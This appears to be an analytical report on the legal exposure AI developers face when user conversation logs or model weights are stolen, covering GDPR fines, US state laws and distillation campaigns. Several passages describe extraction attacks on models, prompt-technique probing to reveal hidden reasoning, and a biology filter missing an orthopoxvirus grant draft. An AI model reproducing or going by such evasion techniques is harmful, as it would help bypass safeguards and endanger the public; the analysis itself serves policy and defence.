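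RAND's Security Levels are based on the attacker, whereas Article 32 is based on the harm to individuals, so no Security Level is equivalent to compliance. A small database of psychiatric notes may need more protection than a large one of recipe requests, even if the same criminals are interested in both. The legal minimum is not necessarily low, and it rises as better defences become affordable and as a service stores more about people. The CJEU accepted that controllers have some discretion, but it also described the required measures as intended to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible", and a rich developer would be unwise to assume that a court will interpret that phrase leniently.

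### Reporting a breach

Under Article 33, a controller must notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can supply details later, and it must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires it to tell the people affected without undue delay. It doesn't have to tell them if encryption makes the data unreadable to the thief, which is another reason to keep a memory store's encryption keys separate from the data.

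The deadline for reporting a breach does not start until the company knows about the intrusion, and the inference providers in Dragos's study did not know. Poor detection can therefore delay the duty to report, though it may itself violate the security requirements of Article 32. A processor must tell its customer about a breach without undue delay, and the EDPB's guidance treats the customer as aware once it has been told.

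These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The package has since split in two, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The part that delays duties under the AI Act became law in July 2026, and the part that amends the GDPR is still in negotiation. The Council of the EU, which represents the 27 member governments, agreed its position on the GDPR amendments on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

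The Council would require controllers to notify the regulator only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would give them 96 hours to do so, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. The Commission had proposed the same threshold and deadline. The Commission wanted companies to report data breaches and other cyber incidents through a single EU portal, but the Council prefers a portal in each country, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

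The higher threshold would probably matter more than the extra day. The law firm Taylor Wessing calls the current threshold "a relatively low bar" in *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*. If an intruder copied the names and work email addresses of 500 business customers, the developer would probably have to report it today but might not under the new rule. It would still have to report a leak of conversations about depression. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) notes that the EDPB and the EU's own data-protection supervisor support both changes and expect them to reduce paperwork without weakening protection. They may be right, but a regulator that hears only about serious breaches could miss a series of small ones at the same supplier. Companies also judge the risk themselves, and some will underestimate it.

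The Commission proposed that data should not count as personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify anyone from them. The Council rejected that change to the definition, but Cornelißen points out that it kept part of the idea in a new article on pseudonymised data (data stripped of names and other direct identifiers). Such data would fall outside the GDPR for an outside recipient who could not identify the people, though never for a processor. A research company that received conversation logs on those terms would have no GDPR duty to secure them. Assuming that a recipient cannot identify people from conversations is risky, because the farmer's neighbours could still recognise the farmer from a memory entry with the name removed.

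The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position on these proposals. Its industry and civil liberties committees produced a joint draft report in June 2026, and Rudl expects Parliament's decision in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that, so the threshold, the deadline and the portals are still undecided. As of December 2026, the 72-hour rule remains in force. The Commission did not propose changing Article 32, so developers would still have to secure the data even if the duty to report became lighter.

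### Duties in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The nearest thing to a nationwide duty to secure personal data comes from the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer deceives its customers if it promises to delete conversations and keeps them, or claims a level of security that it doesn't provide. Weak security can be unfair even if the company promised nothing. The FTC must then show that the weak security causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

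Like Article 32, this weighs harm against cost, but the FTC has to prove its case, whereas under the GDPR the controller has to prove that its measures were adequate. In 2015 a US appeals court confirmed that the FTC could pursue the hotel company Wyndham over poor data security. But in 2018 another court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do.

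California goes further than the FTC by requiring some companies to have their security audited every year. The rules, which took effect in January 2026, cover businesses that make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also cover businesses with revenue above about $26.6 million that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers. Any developer with a popular chatbot is probably covered. The auditor may be an employee but must be independent of the work under review. The audit must examine areas such as encryption, access controls and the oversight of suppliers. Companies with revenue above $100 million have until April 2028 to complete their first audit reports, so the audits have yet to produce much evidence about how well developers protect conversations.

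American health-data law depends heavily on who holds the information. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and the companies that handle patient records for them. A developer that processes records for a hospital must sign a contract agreeing to protect them and must follow HIPAA's security rule. If a patient describes the symptoms in those records to the developer's consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally does not apply to the conversation. The FTC has a breach-notification rule for health apps and similar services outside HIPAA, but it is unclear whether the rule covers general-purpose chatbots. The GDPR, by contrast, treats the symptoms as sensitive data in both the hospital's records and the chatbot conversation.

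## Does losing user data cost a developer more in law than losing model weights?

Losing user data usually costs a developer more, mainly because people can sue over their own data but have no comparable right when someone steals a model's weights. The maximum fines differ less. In the European Union, a developer that fails to secure the weights of a very capable model risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is between the GDPR's limits of 2% and 4% for failing to secure personal data. California's maximum for a similar failure is $1 million, and New York will soon have a comparable law. But European regulators have collected very little of the fines they have imposed under the GDPR, so the maximum fines are a poor guide to what a leak costs.

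### Laws that require security for weights

Some of the voluntary commitments that RAND described in 2024 have since become law. The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk. The developer must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. One of the Act's explanatory recitals, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions model theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, so the protection can extend to training methods. The recital doesn't mention customers' conversations, which the GDPR already covers.

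The Act does not define "adequate". A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should state which attackers, including insiders, their defences are meant to stop. They should then choose protections for the weights to match, such as encrypting them, restricting access to them and having outsiders test the defences.

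The security commitment in the Code ends once the developer publishes the weights. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This fits the safety rationale, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. The GDPR has no such exemption, so a tenant's conversation log stays protected even if another company has leaked similar ones.

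California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for that protection, so a developer can comply by publishing a modest plan and following it. A cautious company has a reason to promise less, because it risks a penalty if it falls short of a more ambitious plan.

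New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote it to follow that law more closely. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026).

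| | GDPR | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | People the data describe | The public, from systemic risks | The public, from catastrophic risks | The public, from catastrophic risks |
| What developers must secure | Personal data | Models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure | Unreleased weights, as set out in the developer's own framework | Unreleased weights, as set out in the developer's own framework |
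| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | "Without undue delay"; five days for stolen weights under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Must a developer report stolen weights if nobody has been hurt? | Only if the weights contain personal data and the theft may put people at risk | Yes, if it signed the Code | No | No |
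| Maximum penalty | 2% of turnover or €10 million (Article 32); 4% or €20 million (Article 5); whichever is higher | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can take the developer to task | National regulators; individuals can sue for compensation | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
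| Position in December 2026 | In force since 2018 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not yet in force |

Both states' laws make unauthorised access to weights reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy copied a leading model's weights and stored them on a server abroad, the developer would not have to tell either state until someone was hurt, even though the authorities could do most to prepare before anyone used the copy. If the spy instead took a database of conversations about depression, the developer would have 72 hours from discovering the theft to report it under the GDPR. California's attorney general could still seek a penalty under SB 53 after a theft of weights if the developer had ignored its own framework, but would first have to learn of the theft.

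The European rules also have a gap, because models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. For newer models, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The American laws may not last, because a draft federal bill would override state AI laws and give the federal government the power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

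### Maximum fines for one developer

For a developer with worldwide turnover of €50 billion, the limits work out as follows.

| Failure | Limit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate security for personal data (GDPR, Article 32) | 2% | €1 billion |
| Inadequate security for a model with systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55) | 3% | €1.5 billion |
| Breach of the GDPR's basic principles (Article 5) | 4% | €2 billion |
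| Failure to follow its own framework (SB 53) | $1 million | About 0.002% of turnover |
| Repeated failure to follow its own framework (RAISE Act) | $3 million | About 0.005% of turnover |

A single database left open could breach both Article 32 and Article 5 of the GDPR, since Article 5 also requires data to be kept secure. The limits on fines don't add up to 6%, because the total for linked violations cannot exceed the limit for the most serious one. Even so, the developer should treat €2 billion as its maximum exposure for user data, a third more than its maximum for weights in the EU. California would have to prove more than a thousand violations of SB 53 for penalties to reach even half of that €2 billion.

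These are all maximum fines, and regulators must consider how serious the failure was, how long it lasted and what the company did to limit the harm. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines on model developers only for intentional or negligent violations, and the CJEU has required the same for GDPR fines since 2023. A developer whose sound defences fail against a top-priority state operation might therefore owe no fine under either law.

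### Claims by the people affected

Fines go to the state, but the GDPR also lets people claim compensation from a company whose violation harmed them, with no upper limit. VB's claim in Bulgaria was for about €510. The CJEU has held that there is no minimum level of harm, though claimants must show that they suffered some. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, holding that losing control of one's data can itself count as harm. It suggested that around €100 might be suitable compensation in that case, which concerned data that outsiders had collected from Facebook. At that rate, a leak affecting 10 million people could cost €1 billion if they all claimed. Most people won't go to court for €100, but consumer organisations can bring claims for many people at once.

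In California, people don't have to prove any financial loss to claim after certain breaches. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) entitles each of them to between $107 and $799 per incident, or their actual losses if those are higher. The amounts were $100 to $750 until an adjustment for inflation in 2025. Several conditions limit these claims:

- The data must be of a listed kind, such as a name together with medical information or a passport number, or an email address together with a password that opens the account.
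- The data must have been unencrypted, and an unauthorised person must have taken them or received them.
- The leak must have resulted from the company's failure to maintain reasonable security.
- The claimant must give the company 30 days' notice and a chance to put the violation right. Improving security after the breach doesn't count as putting it right.

Suppose a thief copies the names and conversation logs of 2 million Californians, 5% of whom had described their medical history in enough detail to have a claim. Those 100,000 people could claim a total of between $10.7 million and $79.9 million. If the thief also got everyone's email address and working password, all 2 million could claim, and the total would rise to between $214 million and about $1.6 billion. Well-run services store passwords only in scrambled form, so the higher total would require a second security failure.

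The law therefore makes some data more expensive to lose than the harm would suggest. A leaked conversation showing that a user is hiding a debt from their spouse may do more harm than a leaked password to an account the user has abandoned, but only the password is on California's list. A user whose leaked conversation contains nothing on the list may still have a claim under other laws, but without a guaranteed minimum payment.

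Actual payments are usually much smaller than the statutory amounts. In 2022, the phone company T-Mobile agreed to pay $350 million over a breach that affected about 76 million people across the United States, which is less than $5 each. It also promised to spend $150 million on security. The comparison isn't exact, because many of those people had no claim under California's law. But companies settle such cases for less than the statutory amounts because either side might lose at trial. AI services can also reduce their exposure through terms that require private arbitration and rule out class actions.

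A theft of weights creates no such claims. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and the RAISE Act states that it creates no right for private parties to sue. Both laws leave other legal rights untouched, so someone injured with the help of a stolen model could try to sue the developer for negligence. They would have to prove that the stolen copy contributed to the injury and persuade the court to hold the developer responsible for someone else's crime. The developer would also be a victim and could sue the thief for taking its trade secrets, but it would need to find a thief who could pay damages.

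### What happened to OpenAI's fine

In the best-known attempt to fine an AI developer under the GDPR, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public awareness campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI had failed to report the ChatGPT fault of March 2023, had trained on personal data without a proper legal basis, had not informed people adequately, and had not checked users' ages. A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without ruling on what OpenAI had done.

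The court annulled the whole decision, as OpenAI's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, announced, but it examined only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, which was about jurisdiction. A company with a main establishment in the EU answers mostly to the regulator of the country where that establishment is. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act against it. On 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante issued its fine, the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment and became the lead regulator.

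The Garante argued that the violations had ended before OpenAI established itself in Ireland, so it still had authority over them. According to PPC Land (2026), the court replied that telling finished violations from continuing ones would require examining the merits, and that it had to settle jurisdiction first. It followed a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the old one has made its final decision. Other national regulators had handed their files to Ireland.

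The ruling is procedurally reasonable. It also means that a company under investigation can change its regulator by opening a subsidiary, even if that isn't its aim. The DPC could still take up the allegations against OpenAI, more than three years after the fault.

In 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million, mainly over its legal basis for using data and its lack of age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore slightly overstates when it calls the Garante's decision against OpenAI the only final one in Europe about the launch of generative AI. Neither case was decided on how well the company had secured its storage. South Korea fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (about $2,800) for reporting the March 2023 leak too late, after a fault exposed the details of 687 people there.

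### How much regulators collect

By September 2026 the DPC, the lead regulator for many technology companies, had levied about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million, or less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

The figure is low partly because payment is delayed. An Irish court must confirm a fine before the company has to pay it, and companies appeal against the largest fines. They will eventually have to pay if they lose, but some appeals succeed. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules but found that the regulator had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault or whether the amount was proportionate.

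Fines are also rare. PPC Land cites EDPB figures showing that 1.3% of GDPR cases led to a fine between 2018 and 2023. Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, totaling €47,000. Many of those cases were probably minor complaints that deserved no fine, so these figures don't measure how often serious offenders escape. They do suggest that a regulator with few staff can pursue only a handful of cases.

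The largest fines mostly punish how companies use data. The Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million in September over location data, and most of Ireland's 2025 total came from a decision about TikTok's transfers of data abroad. Fines for poor security have been much smaller:

- In September 2024 the DPC fined Meta €91 million for storing some users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems. It found violations of both Article 5 and Article 32, but no evidence that anyone had misused the passwords.
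- In October 2025 the British regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million, after hackers took data about 6.6 million people. Capita's systems raised an alarm within ten minutes, but its staff took 58 hours to isolate the infected device.
- In January 2026 the French regulator fined the telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile €42 million in total, after an intruder reached data on about 24 million customer contracts, including some bank details.

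Meta's fine was about 0.07% of its annual turnover, far below the 4% limit. The French and British fines come to roughly €2 for each contract or person affected. Regulators don't calculate fines that way, but at a similar rate, the developer with €50 billion of turnover would pay about €20 million, or 0.04%, for a chatbot with 10 million users. Conversations are more revealing than phone contracts, so a regulator could reasonably impose a fine several times as large and stay well below the limit.

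The AI Act has hardly had time to produce a comparable record, since the Commission's power to fine model developers is only four months old. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may face similar constraints. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites research by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget too small for the work ahead. But the Commission deals with developers directly, so a dispute like the one between Rome and Dublin is less likely.

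### Pressure without fines

The GDPR can constrain developers even when they pay no fine, because regulators can also order a company to stop processing data. Such orders have changed how AI companies behave. In March 2023 the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data, citing that month's data leak among other concerns. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and within weeks added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for users to opt out of having their data used for training. The changes remained after the court annulled the fine.

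The DPC has obtained results in a similar way. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta went ahead almost a year later, after adding clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Italy still had a ban on DeepSeek in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

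An order can cost far more than a fine. If the developer with €50 billion of turnover earned a fifth of it in the EU, a suspension there would cost it about €27 million a day in revenue, more than the DPC had collected from all companies in its history. But most of these orders concerned what companies did with personal data, and a regulator may hesitate to shut down a popular service over a leak the company has already fixed. The AI Act gives the Commission comparable powers over models, including the power to demand corrective measures, so orders also give developers some reason to protect weights.

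In the United States, the FTC's security orders commonly last 20 years and require an independent assessment every two years. A company under such an order must keep paying for security long after the public has forgotten the leak, or risk further penalties.

Customers may react before any court does. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, about 17 months after disclosing a breach that affected almost 7 million people. Its sales were already falling before the breach, so the breach was probably not the only cause. An AI developer with healthy sales could survive a similar breach, particularly if users have years of conversations in its service and find it inconvenient to leave. Business customers have more leverage because they negotiate contracts, and one that has to notify its own clients about a leak will want someone else to pay for it.

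A theft of weights affects customers less directly than a loss of user data. The letting agency can keep using the model, and its tenants' data are just as safe unless the thief took them too. The developer may still lose sales if a competitor offers the stolen model more cheaply, but that loss would occur even if there were no law on security.

### When weights are personal data

The comparison changes if the weights themselves contain personal data, but regulators disagree about whether they do.

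Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, which the DPC had requested, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or that users could obtain such data through their questions, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They should also consider people who were never meant to have access to the model, which would include a thief.

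Hamburg's data-protection commissioner had taken the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper, concluding that a large language model contains no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and adjusts numbers that represent relationships between them, so on this view the weights contain no record about a particular person. If the model produces someone's address, it generates the address anew, and the GDPR applies to that output. The commissioner considered attacks that extract training data too laborious to change this conclusion. Merely storing a model would therefore not be processing personal data, and stealing one would not be a personal data breach.

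The Hamburg view describes the file format correctly, but the format doesn't determine whether someone can recover information from the file. A compressed document contains no readable names either, yet nobody would call it anonymous. How much a thief could extract matters more, and experiments have partly measured this.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating it and sometimes produced passages copied from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct training examples for about $200. Nearly 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI has since blocked this method.

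Someone with the weights has a better method, which is to use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues gave short passages from books to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public, and used these probabilities to calculate how likely it was to continue them word for word. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, the chance of an exact 50-token continuation was above one half. In November 2025, a Munich court held, on similar evidence, that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics in their weights. That was a copyright case, but the ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea that weights store only abstract relationships.

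A private person's data is not much like Harry Potter or a hit song, though. Models memorise text best when they see it many times, and a famous book appears all over the internet, while an ordinary person's address may appear once and leave no recoverable trace. The risk is higher for public figures and people whose details many websites have copied. It would also rise if a developer trained a model repeatedly on a small set of conversation logs without removing names. The answer therefore depends on the model, as the EDPB says, and Hamburg's general rule seems too broad.

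If thieves took a model that fails the EDPB's test, the developer would have to treat the theft as a personal data breach. The GDPR's reporting rules and right to compensation would then apply in addition to the AI Act. In theory, a developer with €50 billion of turnover could face fines of up to €2 billion under the GDPR and €1.5 billion under the AI Act, although the EU's rule against punishing the same conduct twice might reduce the total. Encrypting the stored weights would help under both laws.

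A developer can prepare for this by testing its models for memorised personal data before anyone steals them. If it finds none, it has evidence that a theft is unlikely to put anyone at risk, which is the GDPR's condition for not reporting. If it hasn't tested, it would have to start during the 72 hours allowed for reporting. Suppose the tests showed that a model could output the phone numbers of 300 private individuals. At the €100 each suggested by the German court, their claims would total €30,000, compared with €1 billion for the 10 million users in a leak of conversation logs. Personal data in the weights would therefore add a reporting duty that California and New York don't impose, but probably wouldn't increase damages much.

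## Could stolen user data help someone build a dangerous model?

User data can contain some of what makes a model powerful, just as model weights can contain personal data. The safety order given earlier ranks user data last because it assumes a low proliferation hazard, meaning that stealing user data would do little to help anyone obtain dangerous AI capabilities. This assumption is fair for almost any single conversation, but weaker for very large collections of conversations and for the few conversations that contain dangerous answers.

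### Why the hazard looks low

A stolen conversation log, unlike stolen weights, can't answer a new question. It contains only the answers that the model gave to other people.

Most of those answers are also about ordinary matters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly 80% of conversations on consumer accounts involved practical guidance, looking up information or writing. Programming made up 4.2% of messages. The study left out business accounts, where code and company documents are probably more common. Someone building a weapon would learn nothing useful from a leak of the tenant's questions about rent, though the leak could hurt the tenant.

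### How stored replies can train another model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer collects prompts and the teacher's reply to each. At each point in a reply, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability of the teacher's token. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so the error falls from 2.3 to 0.7 when training raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5. After training on enough replies, the student writes code or works through problems in much the same way as the teacher.

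Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some also distil competitors' models. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had "partly" used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok. Conversation logs already contain the paired prompts and replies used in distillation, so anyone who stole enough logs could train a model on them without first collecting their own.

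The student needs to be a fairly capable model already, and its developer needs computing power, so stolen logs are much less useful to a small terrorist group than to a rival company or a state. The danger to the public is that Anthropic's filters and monitoring do not carry over to the student, whose developer may release it with weak safeguards or none. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the company's own experiments, in which a distilled model could help people towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning skill improving performance at nearly everything, but did not say how large the effect was.

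### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its model Claude in China, so developers there have used fake accounts and resellers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that three of these developers had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic published much larger numbers in September.

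| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds, part of the 24,000 |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
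| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not reported |

Some exchanges did not become training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its research. Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi, though it saved at least some of them for training.

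The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. But other American developers have made similar accusations. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a memo to Congress in February, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and accused Moonshot in September, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Google has described "commercially motivated" actors who prompt its model Gemini thousands of times to copy it, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

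*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) supports the general picture. The US agencies name six companies that have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024, and consider distillation the core of those companies' strategy. At least one detail looks wrong, because the agencies date DeepSeek's copying of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mid-2025 at the latest, and that model came out in September 2025.

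### A campaign beside a log store

The campaigns in the table total about 206 million exchanges. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about as many as that in two hours. A thief who copied 1% of one week's logs would have 180 million messages and their replies, more than Alibaba collected in three months. A full week's logs would include roughly 750 million messages about programming.

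Anthropic has not published a total for Claude, but it has mentioned one customer, a studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on dating apps. The studio generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, nearly six times as many as Xiaomi's entire campaign.

If each exchange takes up 8 kilobytes, 180 million exchanges would total about 1.4 terabytes. A developer might notice a transfer that large, as it might with weights, but Anthropic describes suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters taking more than a terabyte from a technology provider.

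User logs are less valuable for training a model than their volume suggests. They include requests for recipes, repeated questions and abandoned conversations, and a free service may have answered with a weaker model. Distillers, by contrast, design their prompts to draw out coding, tool use and long chains of reasoning. Still, AI developers have made an effort to get ordinary users' conversations. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Xiaomi saved its own customers' sessions and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. According to Anthropic, those sessions contained names, contact information and company data from hundreds of users. Stolen logs could likewise be used to train someone else's model and harm the people whose information they contain.

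### Why steal what is for sale?

The usual reply is that a thief doesn't need to break in, because the public service sells similar outputs. At an assumed five cents per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.5 million, which is small compared with the training costs RAND cited for leading models. A buyer can also choose the questions and get answers from the newest model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Logs stolen then would have contained mostly replies from older models.

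This reply weakened during 2026. Developers now look for customers who behave like distillers. OpenAI, for example, watches for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If that lasts, a campaign that used to take three months would need 2.5 to 25 years to gather the same amount.

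The reduction may cover only part of what distillers collect. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted is 10 to 100 times lower. These tokens are the working that a model writes before its answer, and distillers value them because they show the model being trained how to reach a result. Distillers may still be able to buy plenty of finished answers. They have also found ways around earlier defences, so the figure from October may not hold for long.

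None of these defences would stop someone who copied the logs from the developer's storage, because that person never sends a prompt. As buying model outputs gets harder, stealing them becomes relatively more attractive, and what the thief gets depends on what the developer stores. Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning, but Anthropic's service can retrieve the full, encrypted version for later turns of the conversation. A thief who obtained the full reasoning and could decrypt it would have material that the public service is designed to withhold. Such logs are closer to a trade secret than to a customer record, and a draft standard for SL5 already counts model outputs among a developer's critical assets.

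Distillers can also buy conversations from resellers, as SenseTime did. Some resellers save users' exchanges without telling them. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax wanted the conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct campaigns. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms are also helping to supply data that trains Chinese models. A developer with perfectly secure storage would still lose these conversations, because the reseller has its own copy.

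### Dangerous answers in the logs

Safeguards sometimes fail, and the log then records both the harmful answer and the prompt that produced it. The prompt may be more useful to a thief than the answer, because the thief could use it to ask the public service further questions until the developer blocks it. Finding such prompts by experiment takes effort. One of the developers that Anthropic investigated sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and that developer built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. A thief with the logs of a popular service could avoid much of this effort by searching them for prompts that had already worked for other people.

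Users also put their own dangerous knowledge into conversations. Anthropic described a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on a highly lethal form of bird flu. Anthropic's filters had restricted the work to its weakest models, and the company judged that their help was mostly clerical. The researcher's unpublished plans were more hazardous than Claude's replies. Anthropic didn't publish the researcher's name or techniques, but someone who stole the conversation log would have both.

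Conversations that contain a seriously harmful answer are rare. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. No developer has published the share of all conversations that are seriously harmful, but even a tiny share could amount to a lot of text. If one message in a million were harmful, ChatGPT's traffic in July 2025 would have produced 18,000 harmful messages a week.

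A developer can reduce the danger by moving conversations that contain harmful answers out of the general store. Software already screens many of them for signs of misuse, so the developer can put the flagged ones somewhere with stricter access. A thief who reached the general store would then find fewer harmful answers. But the separate store would be a small, concentrated target, particularly as developers often keep flagged conversations longer than others, so it needs better protection than the general store.

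Harmful answers can also be separated out only if the software detects them, so the claim that they are separable is sound for the most obvious cases but doubtful for the most expert ones. Anthropic's biological filters are meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and by design they let through much expert research that could be used for either medicine or harm. In about an hour, one user had Claude draft a complete grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The filters did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A log like that could stay among the harmless ones, where a thief could use a language model to search for it.

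### Files worth spying on

Businesses and officials give AI services documents that a spy would otherwise have to steal from them directly. The campaigns showed this by accident. When Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude, the material arrived at an American company that had not gone looking for it:

- A user who probably had links to the Chinese military uploaded data from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, in order to analyse one person's movements.
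- An engineer working for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and working login credentials from several major companies.
- An IT operator exposed working credentials for a Russian government database while handling data from an agency associated with the Ministry of Defence.

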